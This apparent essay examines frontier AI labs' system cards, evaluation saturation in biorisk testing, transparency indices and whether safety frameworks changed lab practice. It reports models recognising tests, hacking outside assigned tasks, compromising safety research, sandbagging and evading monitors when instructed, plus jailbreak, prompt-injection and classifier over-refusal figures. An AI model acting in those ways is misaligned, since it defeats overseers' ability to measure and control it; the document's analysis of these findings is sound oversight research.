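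The benchmarks are useful to customers, but they don't show how careful Anthropic is. Some of the growth comes from moving scores into the card, since Anthropic had put Sonnet 4.5's in its launch announcement instead. The welfare chapters may matter a great deal if models turn out to have interests, but they don't help a reader judge the risk to people.

The alignment chapter grew and shrank the most in 2026. In June it had 14 pages on evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognize a test, and 11 on grader awareness, which is its reasoning about what will earn a good mark. Both deserve space, because if a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, the other chapters are misleading. The September card had three pages on grader awareness and no section on evaluation awareness. Some of the material may have moved to the risk report that Anthropic published in August, but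 the cut is conspicuous because Anthropic had called the rates of both "significant" in June.

OpenAI's September card has a section on a similar subject, which OpenAI calls metagaming. One lab may have copied the other's addition, or both may have found the same problem. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical review of OpenAI's card, cites a test in which Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being in an evaluation 9.6% of the time, up from 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That increase would have given OpenAI reason to add the section regardless of what Anthropic had published.

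Some new sections respond to experience. The Fable 5.1 card, published after Anthropic disclosed incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, has a section on models that try to hack things outside their assigned task and another on the blind spots of Anthropic's automated behavior tests. Other additions were later dropped. The Mythos Preview card had a 20-page chapter of staff impressions, including two pages on how the model responds to a user who keeps typing "hi," but the Fable 5 card, published two months later, had no such chapter.

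The blog post *Why Claude Opus 4.7 System Card is 232 Pages* describes that card as nine separate assessments in one document, each with its own methods and comparisons against both the previous model and a stronger internal one. This is a fair explanation of why the cards are so long. They also feel repetitive because Anthropic runs many of the same tests on each new model and reports them in the same order.

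Word-for-word copying adds very little to the cards' length. Anthropic's paragraph on its treatment of crowd workers is almost identical in the April, June, July and September 2026 cards, but the entire introduction to the Fable 5.1 card is only three pages long.

### Pages and cost

Labs don't publish the staff hours or money that go into a card, and page counts are a poor substitute. The Mythos Preview card devotes two pages to a virology uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model's help improves people's performance on a task. Such a trial requires recruiting and supervising participants and having experts grade their work. Another two pages list the websites that Anthropic blocked during an academic benchmark, and an engineer could paste in that list within a minute.

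Anthropic held back an early version of Mythos Preview from wide internal use for 24 hours to check its behavior, which it had never done before. The account of that check fills two pages. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misaligned behavior whenever outside customers use it with tools. This may well be the most expensive safeguard in Astra's system card, but OpenAI covers it in one paragraph of the overview and mentions a "significant compute cost" without giving a figure.

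A card can also stay long when a lab leaves out the most expensive work. In the 193-page Opus 5 card, Anthropic explains that it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its view of the risk. The card's biology results come from automated tests, which cost much less to repeat than uplift trials. This is a sensible way to save money, but readers couldn't tell from the card's length that Anthropic had done it.

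### Lessons from company annual reports

Accounting researchers have studied a similar problem for years. *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence, 2017) examined the annual reports that American companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Between 1996 and 2013 the typical report roughly doubled in length and became more repetitive, less specific and harder to read. The researchers used software to sort the text into 150 topics, and three of these accounted for virtually all of the growth: how companies value assets at market prices, their internal controls, and the risks they face. Regulators had introduced or expanded requirements on all three.

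The chapter counts above are a cruder version of the same exercise, and they lead to a different conclusion. Laws on frontier AI mostly concern catastrophic risk, but the chapter on Anthropic's framework tests, which covers that risk, grew by only six pages between Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5.1. Legal duties may explain why labs publish some of this material at all, but they explain little of the recent growth in Anthropic's cards.

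*Lazy Prices* (Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, 2020) compared companies' annual and quarterly filings from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' earlier ones to find the informative parts. Companies that changed their wording a lot tended to do worse afterward than those that barely changed it. Buying shares in the second group and betting against the first would have earned up to about 22% a year after adjusting for risk. Share prices hardly reacted when the filings came out, which suggests that most investors hadn't compared them with the previous ones.

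A company usually starts from last year's text, and its lawyers prefer wording that has already proved safe, so when a sentence changes, there is usually a reason. Labs also work from their previous cards, so comparing successive cards should be useful too. The table compares the executive summaries of the Fable 5 card from June and the Fable 5.1 card from September.

| Subject | June 2026 | September 2026 |
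|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models | "very low" | "low rather than very low" |
| Help with new biological or chemical weapons | Below the threshold, but "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" | Below the threshold, a judgment held "with some uncertainty" |
| Breaking the hacking safeguards | "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" | No evidence of a critical-severity way around them |
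| Other developers' models | Less well aligned than Anthropic's | No comparison |

The first change is probably the most important thing in the September summary. Anthropic had rated this risk as very low in April, June and July, and it raised the rating because incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made Anthropic less certain. The new wording shows that its estimate of the risk rose, but not by how much. Still, a careless lab could easily have left the old wording in place. Anthropic also pointed out the change itself, so readers didn't have to compare the two cards to find it.

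The June summary warned about weapons, giving Anthropic's view that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The September summary omits this warning, even though the newer model scored higher on most of Anthropic's life-science benchmarks. A reader who saw only the September card might conclude that the danger had receded, but Anthropic had probably just stopped repeating the warning.

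The new wording on hacking safeguards is narrower and easier to check than "extremely difficult," because an outsider could disprove it by finding one serious way around the safeguards.

Some changes in wording don't reflect a change in practice. Anthropic's April and June cards describe the model's later training as "substantial," and its July and September cards call it "rigorous." The new word more likely reflects an editor's preference than an improvement in safety practice. Such noise matters less in a comparison of thousands of companies than in a comparison of two cards, where a reader has to judge each change separately.

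Mistakes can also hide a change. The first version of the June summary gave the risk from misaligned models as "low," and Anthropic corrected this to "very low" 16 days later to match the chapter it was summarizing. The September summary said "low," so a reader comparing it with the uncorrected June version would have missed the increase from "very low" to "low," which was the most informative change between the two cards.

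### Simula's comparison of cards

The most detailed outside comparison of cards is *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the security and safety center at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. It compares the Fable 5 card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The center judged the documents and did not test the models.

Simula's analysis found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's own testing software or grading methods, some on very large computing budgets, and some on versions of the model that customers can't use. OpenAI and Google have similar practices. When Simula published it, outsiders couldn't have repeated any of the tests, because Anthropic had shut both models down worldwide to comply with an American export-control order.

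According to Simula, Anthropic provides more information than the other two on how its models compare with rivals' and on contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training and so scores better than it should. But Anthropic has stopped disclosing some of the details about contaminated data that it used to give.

Simula's most serious complaint concerns emphasis. It says Anthropic reported several declines in safety quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and the card's executive summary partly bears this out:

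- The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research when given such work. The executive summary doesn't mention this. It describes the model's alignment as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, and the institute's results come on pages 129 and 130.
- Simula says resistance to prompt injection got worse. The summary calls the model broadly comparable to its predecessors on attacks of this kind and singles out its best result, a record on an outside benchmark.
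- Responses to users who talk about suicide and self-harm also got worse. Here the complaint is weaker, because Anthropic reports "some regressions" on the first page of the summary, although it opens the paragraph by calling the model similar to earlier ones.

Simula's published account gives the sevenfold increase without the underlying rates. If the older models almost never compromised the research, a rate seven times higher could still be low. Even so, a result like this belongs in a summary, especially one that mentions the model's preference for creative tasks.

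Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and considers this a problem for the whole industry. OpenAI's later conduct is mixed. The review *GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI announced Astra as the most aligned model available, but the evidence in the card's overview compares it only with OpenAI's previous model. But OpenAI also disclosed in that overview that Astra had become harder to monitor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable.

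The reviewer had a different objection to the chapter on whether Astra could speed up AI research. Astra's scores had all improved substantially, but OpenAI didn't explain which score would be worrying or what would make the company act. Without that explanation, more results wouldn't help a reader much.

Shared outside tests are more useful. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, runs a benchmark for prompt injection, and both Anthropic and OpenAI report results from it. The reviewer estimates that Fable 5.1 and Astra each cut the rate of successful attacks to about a quarter of that for an earlier model from the same lab, and that Fable 5.1 was still roughly ten times harder to attack than Astra. On OpenAI's own test, the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. But OpenAI uses the same family of automated attackers in training and in that test, so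 some of the gain may not carry over to other attacks. Reporting results from the shared benchmark lets customers compare the two labs, which benefits the one with better defenses.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Simula also criticized Anthropic for a safeguard that, without telling the user, made the model worse at advanced tasks involved in building rival frontier models, such as designing the systems that train them. Anthropic disclosed in the first version of the card that this safeguard "will not be visible to the user," unlike the ones for hacking and biology. A reader quoted the passage on the programmers' forum Hacker News within an hour of someone posting the card there.

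Two days after publication, Anthropic changed the safeguard so that requests of this kind would go to a weaker Claude model instead, and it revised the card to match. The card's list of changes gives no reason, but the timing suggests that criticism contributed. If so, one short passage in a 319-page document led Anthropic to change the safeguard within two days, and few of the longer chapters can have had an effect so quickly. If Anthropic had kept the safeguard secret, users might have taken months to notice that the model was doing worse at these tasks.

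### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

System cards are only part of what labs disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering the data and computing used to build a model, the model itself, and what happens after release. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. That looks like a collapse, but the index had changed in the meantime. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, explains that the researchers raised the bar on several indicators and added new ones. They also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and the image generator Midjourney, which tied for last place with 14 points each. The nine companies in both editions went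 from an average of about 55 to about 49. Their disclosure probably did get somewhat worse, but a drop of six points under tougher criteria is much less dramatic than one of 17. (The rise in 2024 is also partly an artifact, because that was the first year in which companies could submit new information themselves.)

Among the frontier labs, Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. Anthropic's score fell slightly while its cards grew. Anthropic had declined to prepare a report for the index in 2025, so the researchers collected the information themselves, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher. Only 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. If labs were competing hard to look transparent, more of them would presumably have taken part.

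Anthropic still disclosed more than OpenAI on almost every indicator where the two differed. The exceptions were rewards for finding flaws in a company's AI systems and rules for keeping and deleting users' data. Of these two companies, the one with the longer cards was also more transparent, although the index covers much that is unrelated to safety, such as energy use and data workers' pay.

The index also shows what a long card can leave out. OpenAI and Google, among others, scored zero on basic information about the model, including its size and design. Companies usually reported many tests, but Wan and colleagues found that they often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, not even Anthropic, which Simula found was better than its rivals on contamination.

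Wan and colleagues conclude that the spread of scores, from 14 to 95, reflects how much each company cares about transparency more than any industry-wide pressure. IBM, which scored 95, shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list. But the three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, which often want to know what they are buying. These companies therefore seem to have a market incentive to disclose, even if not every company does.

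The frontier labs fit the conclusion even less well. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. If they were competing for first place, at least one of them should have tried to pull ahead. Labs that only want to avoid looking bad can stop once they have matched the others. The researchers also don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the subjects where companies are most secretive.

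## Whether danger tests still distinguish one model from another

The tests for dangerous abilities are the part of a system card most directly related to catastrophe. Labs use them to decide which safeguards a model needs, and readers use them to try to judge how dangerous the model is and how it compares with others. Both tasks have become harder since 2025 because the leading models now do well on most of the tests.

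### One test from start to finish

In September 2026 Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could help someone with a basic scientific education make a known biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so the company chose tasks such a person would need help with. In one set, the model plans every step of obtaining a dangerous virus. In the Virology Capabilities Test, it troubleshoots laboratory work, often from images. In a third test, it tries to design DNA that would get past screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA.

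Readers need to know which parts of the harm no task covers. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, point out that written tests miss the manual skill people acquire only by working in a laboratory. The tests also barely cover how an attacker would get access to a well-equipped laboratory. Readers also need an example question and an explanation of how answers are graded. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA test partly because its automatic grader can reject a workable design and accept one that would not produce a working virus.

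Next, the lab has to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. A model that refuses a question scores zero on it even if it knows the answer, so Anthropic ran these tests on an earlier version without the training that makes the model refuse. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed. The score also depends on the tools, time and number of attempts the model gets, and a reader who doesn't know these can't tell whether an attacker could get better results from the model. A model might also underperform deliberately. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when testers told it to, so a low score is less reassuring than it used to be.

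The lab then compares the score with a baseline. On the virology test, Anthropic calls a result notable if it reaches 22.1%, the average expert score. For the planning tasks, the threshold is 80%, with no human score listed for comparison.

Mythos 5.1 scored 81% and 87% on the two planning tasks and 58% on the virology test. On the DNA test, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, well short of the target. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed the threshold and kept the safeguards it used for earlier models. Higher scores would not have changed this outcome, and Anthropic doesn't say how low the scores would have to be for it to lift the safeguards.

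Anthropic's decision on the next threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon, depended much less on scores. Mythos 5.1 matched the best of 57 people from the top of the American job market in RNA sequence design on a task in that field, and it beat Anthropic's mark on a related task about viral shells. Anthropic still judged it below the threshold, because experts who worked with the model had found that it rarely had new ideas, went along with weak plans and sometimes misreported the conclusions of published papers. Those are good reasons, but they come from a small panel whose members can disagree sharply. Two of the chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it zero.

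### When every leading model passes

A test is saturated when the models taking it do so well that their scores no longer distinguish them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applies the idea to individual questions and counts a question as saturated if the three most capable models in a reference group all get it right.

People who design exams can calculate how much a question reveals about whoever answers it. In a standard model,

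information = a² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance of a correct answer and a measures how sharply the question divides stronger candidates from weaker ones. The information is greatest when p is 50%. At 95% it is about a fifth as much, and at 99% about one twenty-fifth, so a lab would need 25 questions of the last kind to learn as much as it could from one well-chosen question. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) observes that questions far too easy or too hard "consume compute without helping distinguish models." The paper tests shorter sets of questions chosen for how much they reveal, including sets that adapt to each model as it answers. If these work, labs could cut the cost of testing without telling readers less.

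Biology tests saturated quickly. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, a 2025 study of 27 models, found that the best score on the written part of the virology test had more than quadrupled, and that OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as virologists. Ho and Berg examined eight labs in June 2025 and found that fixed sets of questions like these made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Of the three most common sets, only the virology test was not largely saturated, and they also considered it the most informative about real danger.

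By 2026 the virology test had largely stopped separating the leading models too, although none is near a perfect score. Anthropic's September results were 59% for Mythos 5, 58% for Mythos 5.1 and 55% for Opus 5. On an older version of the testing software, Opus 5 had scored 59% and Mythos 5 56%, so the software update reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful. On a test of 300 questions, chance alone would typically move a score near 58% by about three points either way. SecureBio measured a similar score, 61%, for GPT-6.2 Astra. All these models score well over twice the expert average.

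In April 2026, SecureBio tested an unreleased model that beat every expert score on its question-and-answer tests, though the results were less conclusive on tasks where the model worked as an agent. In a talk called *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher described many biology tests as "pretty much saturated." *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many tasks are no longer informative, but a set of difficult ones still distinguishes between models. Recent gains were concentrated in those difficult tasks, which researchers think matter most for real-world risk. A lab that reports only an average over all its questions would hide much of that progress.

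Ho and Berg noticed that low scores on these tests are reassuring but high scores are ambiguous. Suppose that 95% of models that could really help an attacker would beat the experts, and so would 80% of models that couldn't. A reader who initially thinks a model is 50% likely to be dangerous should raise that estimate to 54% if the model beats the experts and lower it to 20% if it doesn't. The test was useful as long as leading models scored below the experts. Now that they all beat them, a lab can publish the result with every release and readers will learn almost nothing from it.

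### What three labs left out of their reports

Even a score that separates models can mislead if the lab doesn't explain how it produced the score. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a reporting standard that all three researchers had helped write. The cards were among the most detailed of the time.

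STREAM has criteria on six subjects: the threat a test relates to, how testers built and graded it, elicitation, the model's results, the human baseline, and the lab's interpretation. Two of the three researchers usually scored each test separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They sent their results to the labs for comment. The table counts the criteria that a lab met at least partly.

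| Model | Test | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | A test of laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each at least partly met by one or more of the three cards, so each lab could have improved its reporting by copying the others. No card met any of the other seven, even partly. No card included an example question, fully described elicitation, or stated what results would have changed the lab's conclusion.

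Such omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggested no progress. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. On a harder version, where the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio recommends the harder version, but it published that recommendation after OpenAI's card came out. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat them on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. Anthropic reported results from 33 private questions about biological weapons without indicating whether they tested factual recall or planning.

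The study covers one subject, one kind of test and one season, and it grades how well labs reported their tests, not how well they ran them. The researchers' overall impression was that reporting had been getting more detailed. Anthropic's September 2026 card fits this, since it gives the scale its experts used and the mark for each automated test.

Broader studies have found similar gaps. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel et al., 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the testers examined, but only 0.35 for the access and resources testers had and 0.15 for how testers were chosen and paid. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results, mostly on ordinary abilities. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. Only one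 party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several parties had reported on the same measure, their scores differed noticeably in about half the cases.

SecureBio has since dealt with part of the problem in biology. Its public dashboard covers models from nine companies over more than three years, all tested with identical settings. Readers can use it to compare labs, which the labs' own cards rarely allow, and it requires very little from the labs.

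### Stein-Perlman's complaint

Soon after Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, made the more basic criticism that the labs' reports mostly failed to support their claims that their models lacked dangerous abilities. OpenAI, for example, said o3 was close to being able to help novices make known biological threats but couldn't yet do so. Yet o3 matched or beat experts on three of its four biology tests, and OpenAI said the fourth was nearly saturated. OpenAI didn't explain why those results showed that the model was still below the threshold. Stein-Perlman thought Google DeepMind's explanation was just as thin. Anthropic said the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold without saying which results led to that conclusion.

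He also thought the labs were drawing out too little of their models' ability. Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a set of AI research tasks, although METR had already got 0.51 from the previous model. Anthropic warned that the two scores weren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind raised its model's score on another AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by allowing it several attempts, as a real user normally could.

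Some of his readers defended the labs. One argued that very high thresholds are reasonable because the tests don't require a model to remember things over a long project or learn as it goes, so a model can do well on them and still be of limited use in practice. Another asked who decides what makes a test good. A few weeks later, Ho and Berg accepted that labs sometimes have to withhold details that could help an attacker, but said this couldn't explain every omission, because labs also left out harmless facts such as the range of possible scores. In one Anthropic trial, the threshold for serious concern was five times a baseline of 25%, which would be 125%.

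The defense of high thresholds may well be right, but much of Stein-Perlman's point holds even if it is. If a model can beat experts on a test and still be of little use to an attacker, a lab should say so and say what else it is relying on. Reed and colleagues found that no card explained what would have changed the lab's mind, which also supports him. That explanation was still missing in 2026. In his November review, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold for new biological weapons, but asked what higher number would have put it above.

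### The ambiguous zone

In February 2026 Anthropic said these decisions had become so difficult because its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly. It can therefore no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, although passing the tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity." It had supported a long trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence, but those results were ambiguous too, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish.

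A six-month trial that began with Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have ended in October, after the company had released Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The result could still have been useful if it had shown that Mythos Preview helped novices a great deal, because the later models would probably help at least as much. If it had shown little help, readers would have learned little about the models then in use. Slow trials can therefore show that current models are dangerous but can hardly show that they are safe, and the quick tests that used to provide reassurance no longer do.

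Ho and Berg warn that a laboratory study may exaggerate the danger by giving participants equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, or understate it by allowing less time than a determined attacker would take. A compromise is to test how much models help people with tasks on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues took this approach in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) because benchmark scores had left it unclear whether novices benefit. Such studies are faster, but they leave out the laboratory work that skeptics consider the main obstacle.

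### From "it can't" to "we can stop it"

Labs responded to the ambiguity by changing what they claimed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution. In July 2025 OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks, while admitting that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Within about three months of Stein-Perlman's first critique, Google DeepMind and xAI had also said that their best models might have dangerous biological abilities. By November 2026 this was normal for a release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that safeguards on biology and hacking allow the company to offer Fable to everyone.

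A lab has to prove more once its model can help with a weapon. Until then, it doesn't matter who uses the model or whether someone steals it. After that, the lab must show that its safeguards catch dangerous requests in every product that uses the model, and that nobody can take the model and run it without those safeguards.

Safeguards also have to stop people who keep trying. If a classifier stops 99% of attempts and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and a lab may ban the attacker after the first few, but an average block rate is still a poor measure of protection against a persistent attacker. OpenAI accounts for this in one of its tests of Astra, which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attacks.

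Anthropic says that once it has the right safeguards in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is reasonable for the decision at hand, but readers may lose information they need to judge what would happen if someone stole the model.

But readers may learn more about the labs, because strong safeguards are harder to fake than a high test score. When Stein-Perlman reviewed the new claims in the summer of 2025, he found clear differences between companies whose models had similar abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI had published reasonable plans and decent evidence that their classifiers were hard to bypass. Google DeepMind had said almost nothing about its classifiers, and xAI had mentioned "filters" without explaining what they were.

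He was less impressed by what the labs said about model theft. Anthropic claimed to be protected against organized criminals, but its standard left out insiders who could get access to the systems that handle the model. OpenAI said it had reduced the risk enough but didn't say which attackers it could keep out. Security is hard to demonstrate in public because a detailed description would help a thief, so readers mostly have to trust the labs' claims.

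### Which subjects still have useful tests

Whether more testing has told readers more depends on the subject.

| Subject | Do tests still separate leading models? | Main basis for the labs' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons | Barely | Precaution |
| New biological weapons | Yes, mostly in trials with people | Experts' judgment |
| Hacking | Yes | Tests and experts' judgment |
| Online influence campaigns | No | Anthropic calls its result inconclusive |
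| Speeding up AI research | Automated tests no longer do | Staff experience and measures of the pace of research |

Tests on known biological weapons are the closest match to the inflation critics describe, because labs keep reporting scores that no longer affect the decision. But these tests are automated and cheap to repeat, so they make up little of labs' safety spending.

The more expensive tests of whether models can help develop new weapons still distinguish one recent model from another. Anthropic had teams use Mythos 5.2 to write research plans, including some on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans made with Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These figures are estimates by a few graders, and Mowshowitz doubts that the method would reveal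 a sudden jump in ability before it was too late.

Hacking tests still distinguish models best. In June 2026, Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of Opus 4.8 at tasks such as exploiting software flaws, though only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. In September, Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost every hacking test in its card. One likely reason is that testers can use real software, which provides harder targets as models improve, and can check automatically whether an attack works. The thresholds are also closer to what the tests measure. Under one of the two conditions in OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of that level. OpenAI at first could not rule out that Astra had reached it, then confirmed within a month that it had, which no lab has managed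 for biology.

Anthropic's test of online influence campaigns has already stopped being useful. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored high enough to suggest a dangerous ability to manipulate people, but Anthropic drew no conclusion because the test appears to be saturated and its targets were simulated.

In AI research, labs have replaced their older tests with direct measures. Recent Claude models beat the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tasks, and the company no longer runs them. It now asks whether AI has doubled the pace of its own progress for a sustained period, and whether a model could replace its researchers. These questions address the danger much more directly, but the answers depend on internal data that Anthropic mostly withholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists a change to this threshold since the previous report, which makes decisions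 harder to compare over time. In November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Since the threshold is 2, this estimate is a better guide to how close Anthropic is to it than another set of near-perfect scores would be. The estimate is also the main reason Mowshowitz disputes the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

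## Whether the commitments changed what labs do

A lab can run the tests and build the safeguards in its safety framework for reasons other than the framework itself. Its staff may have worried about biological weapons before the framework existed, or its lawyers and customers may have wanted the same protections. To measure what a commitment changed, researchers would need to know what the lab would have done without it. They can't observe that, so they have to rely on imperfect comparisons.

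### The comparisons available

The simplest test is to compare a lab before and after it made a commitment, but this doesn't show whether the commitment caused any change. Anthropic adopted its framework in September 2023 and began running strong classifiers to block weapons requests in May 2025. In 2023 its models were of little use to an attacker, so there was little to block. A lab with no framework might have built the same classifiers once its models became dangerous enough to need them.

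Comparing labs that have frameworks with labs that don't is also misleading, because careful labs are more likely to publish one. Suppose 90 of 100 careful labs and 30 of 100 careless labs have a framework, and that 80% of careful labs and 20% of careless ones build good classifiers whether or not they have a framework. Of the 120 labs with a framework, 78 have good classifiers, or 65%. Of the 80 without one, 22 do, or about 28%. The labs with frameworks are more than twice as likely to have good classifiers, even though the frameworks in this example had no effect.

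Real labs differ in other ways too. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had no framework in mid-2026, release models whose weights anyone can download. A lab's classifiers can't protect a model that people run on their own computers.

A decision that costs a lab money or slows it down is better evidence, because it shows that a concern about safety outweighed a commercial interest. It doesn't show that a published promise was the reason. Checking whether the promise required the decision, and whether the lab did more or less than it promised, helps establish that. People inside a lab can also describe what influenced their colleagues, though they usually have a stake in the answer.

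### An inside account of Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky has given the most detailed account of how a framework affected the lab that wrote it. He began advising on Anthropic's policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025. He is not a neutral witness, because he helped invent this kind of policy, led the rewrite that removed the pause commitment, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

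Karnofsky's best example of success is protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model past its safeguards. He believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without the policy or one much like it. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to have them.

Building the classifiers was only part of the job. Engineers had to connect them to the systems that serve customers and keep them fast and cheap as those systems changed. Other staff had to answer customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners offering the models on other platforms ran the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal that the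 company's leaders supported, only some of them would have cooperated, and the protection would have been weak because so many things had to go right.

He says most of the policy's influence came from this shared knowledge of the goal, and the threat of a pause mattered less. This is the most convenient part of his account, since it implies Anthropic lost little by removing the threat. He accepts that it is an open question whether the new version will work as well.

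Having to write reports also had an effect. Karnofsky, who worked on Anthropic's 2025 report on its stronger safeguards, says the company learned from writing it where its biggest weaknesses were. Later, when colleagues discussed loosening a classifier or granting an exemption, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Those conversations may have prevented some bad decisions, though an outsider would not learn about them from the report.

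The results for security were mixed. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security work, which Karnofsky thinks was good. It also led the company to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave its systems, so that stealing such large files would take longer. He considers this a reasonable bet, but worries it drew effort away from small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected against many kinds of attack. This resembles the multitask problem, except that the pressure came from the company's own policy.

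Staff also disagreed about what the policy required. Some thought the company had to prevent even engineers with authorized access to the weights from stealing them, which Karnofsky calls unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover theft by such insiders. He says the company probably met that easier version without the limits on outgoing data.

The policy had the least effect at the capability levels with the strictest requirements. Karnofsky considers those requirements out of reach. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach those levels within two years, and the company would then have had to protect them against government-backed hackers. Staff no longer felt the urgency that had driven the work on classifiers. They could either try long shots that would probably waste their effort, or improve security gradually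 and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

Karnofsky led the removal of the strictest promises, so he has a motive to say that they failed. He also has a motive to say that the rest of the policy worked, but he concedes a good deal against that claim. He is unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks was worth all the effort it took, and he takes responsibility for having emphasized the theft of weights. He first pushed for the rewrite in February 2025 and needed a year to complete it, which suggests that the old text somewhat constrained the company, although large companies are slow to change most things.

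The main reason for doubt is that OpenAI introduced similar safeguards only two months after Anthropic did. OpenAI's own framework called for them, so the timing doesn't count against frameworks in general. But it could also mean that any leading lab with such a capable model would have built similar safeguards by mid-2025, with or without a framework.

Karnofsky also thinks the effect depends on who works at a lab. If a company has little interest in reducing risk and made its commitment in order to look good, he expects the commitment to do almost nothing and to disappear once it becomes a burden. Frameworks would then help most at labs that were already fairly careful.

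### What the safeguards cost

Classifiers use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. Anthropic's researchers reported in January 2025 that an early version raised the computing needed to run a model by 23.7% and led to 38 more refusals per 10,000 requests in ordinary use. A year later they reported a redesigned system that refused about five in 10,000 and needed far less computing. A lab would probably keep a safeguard even without a promise once its drawbacks are this small.

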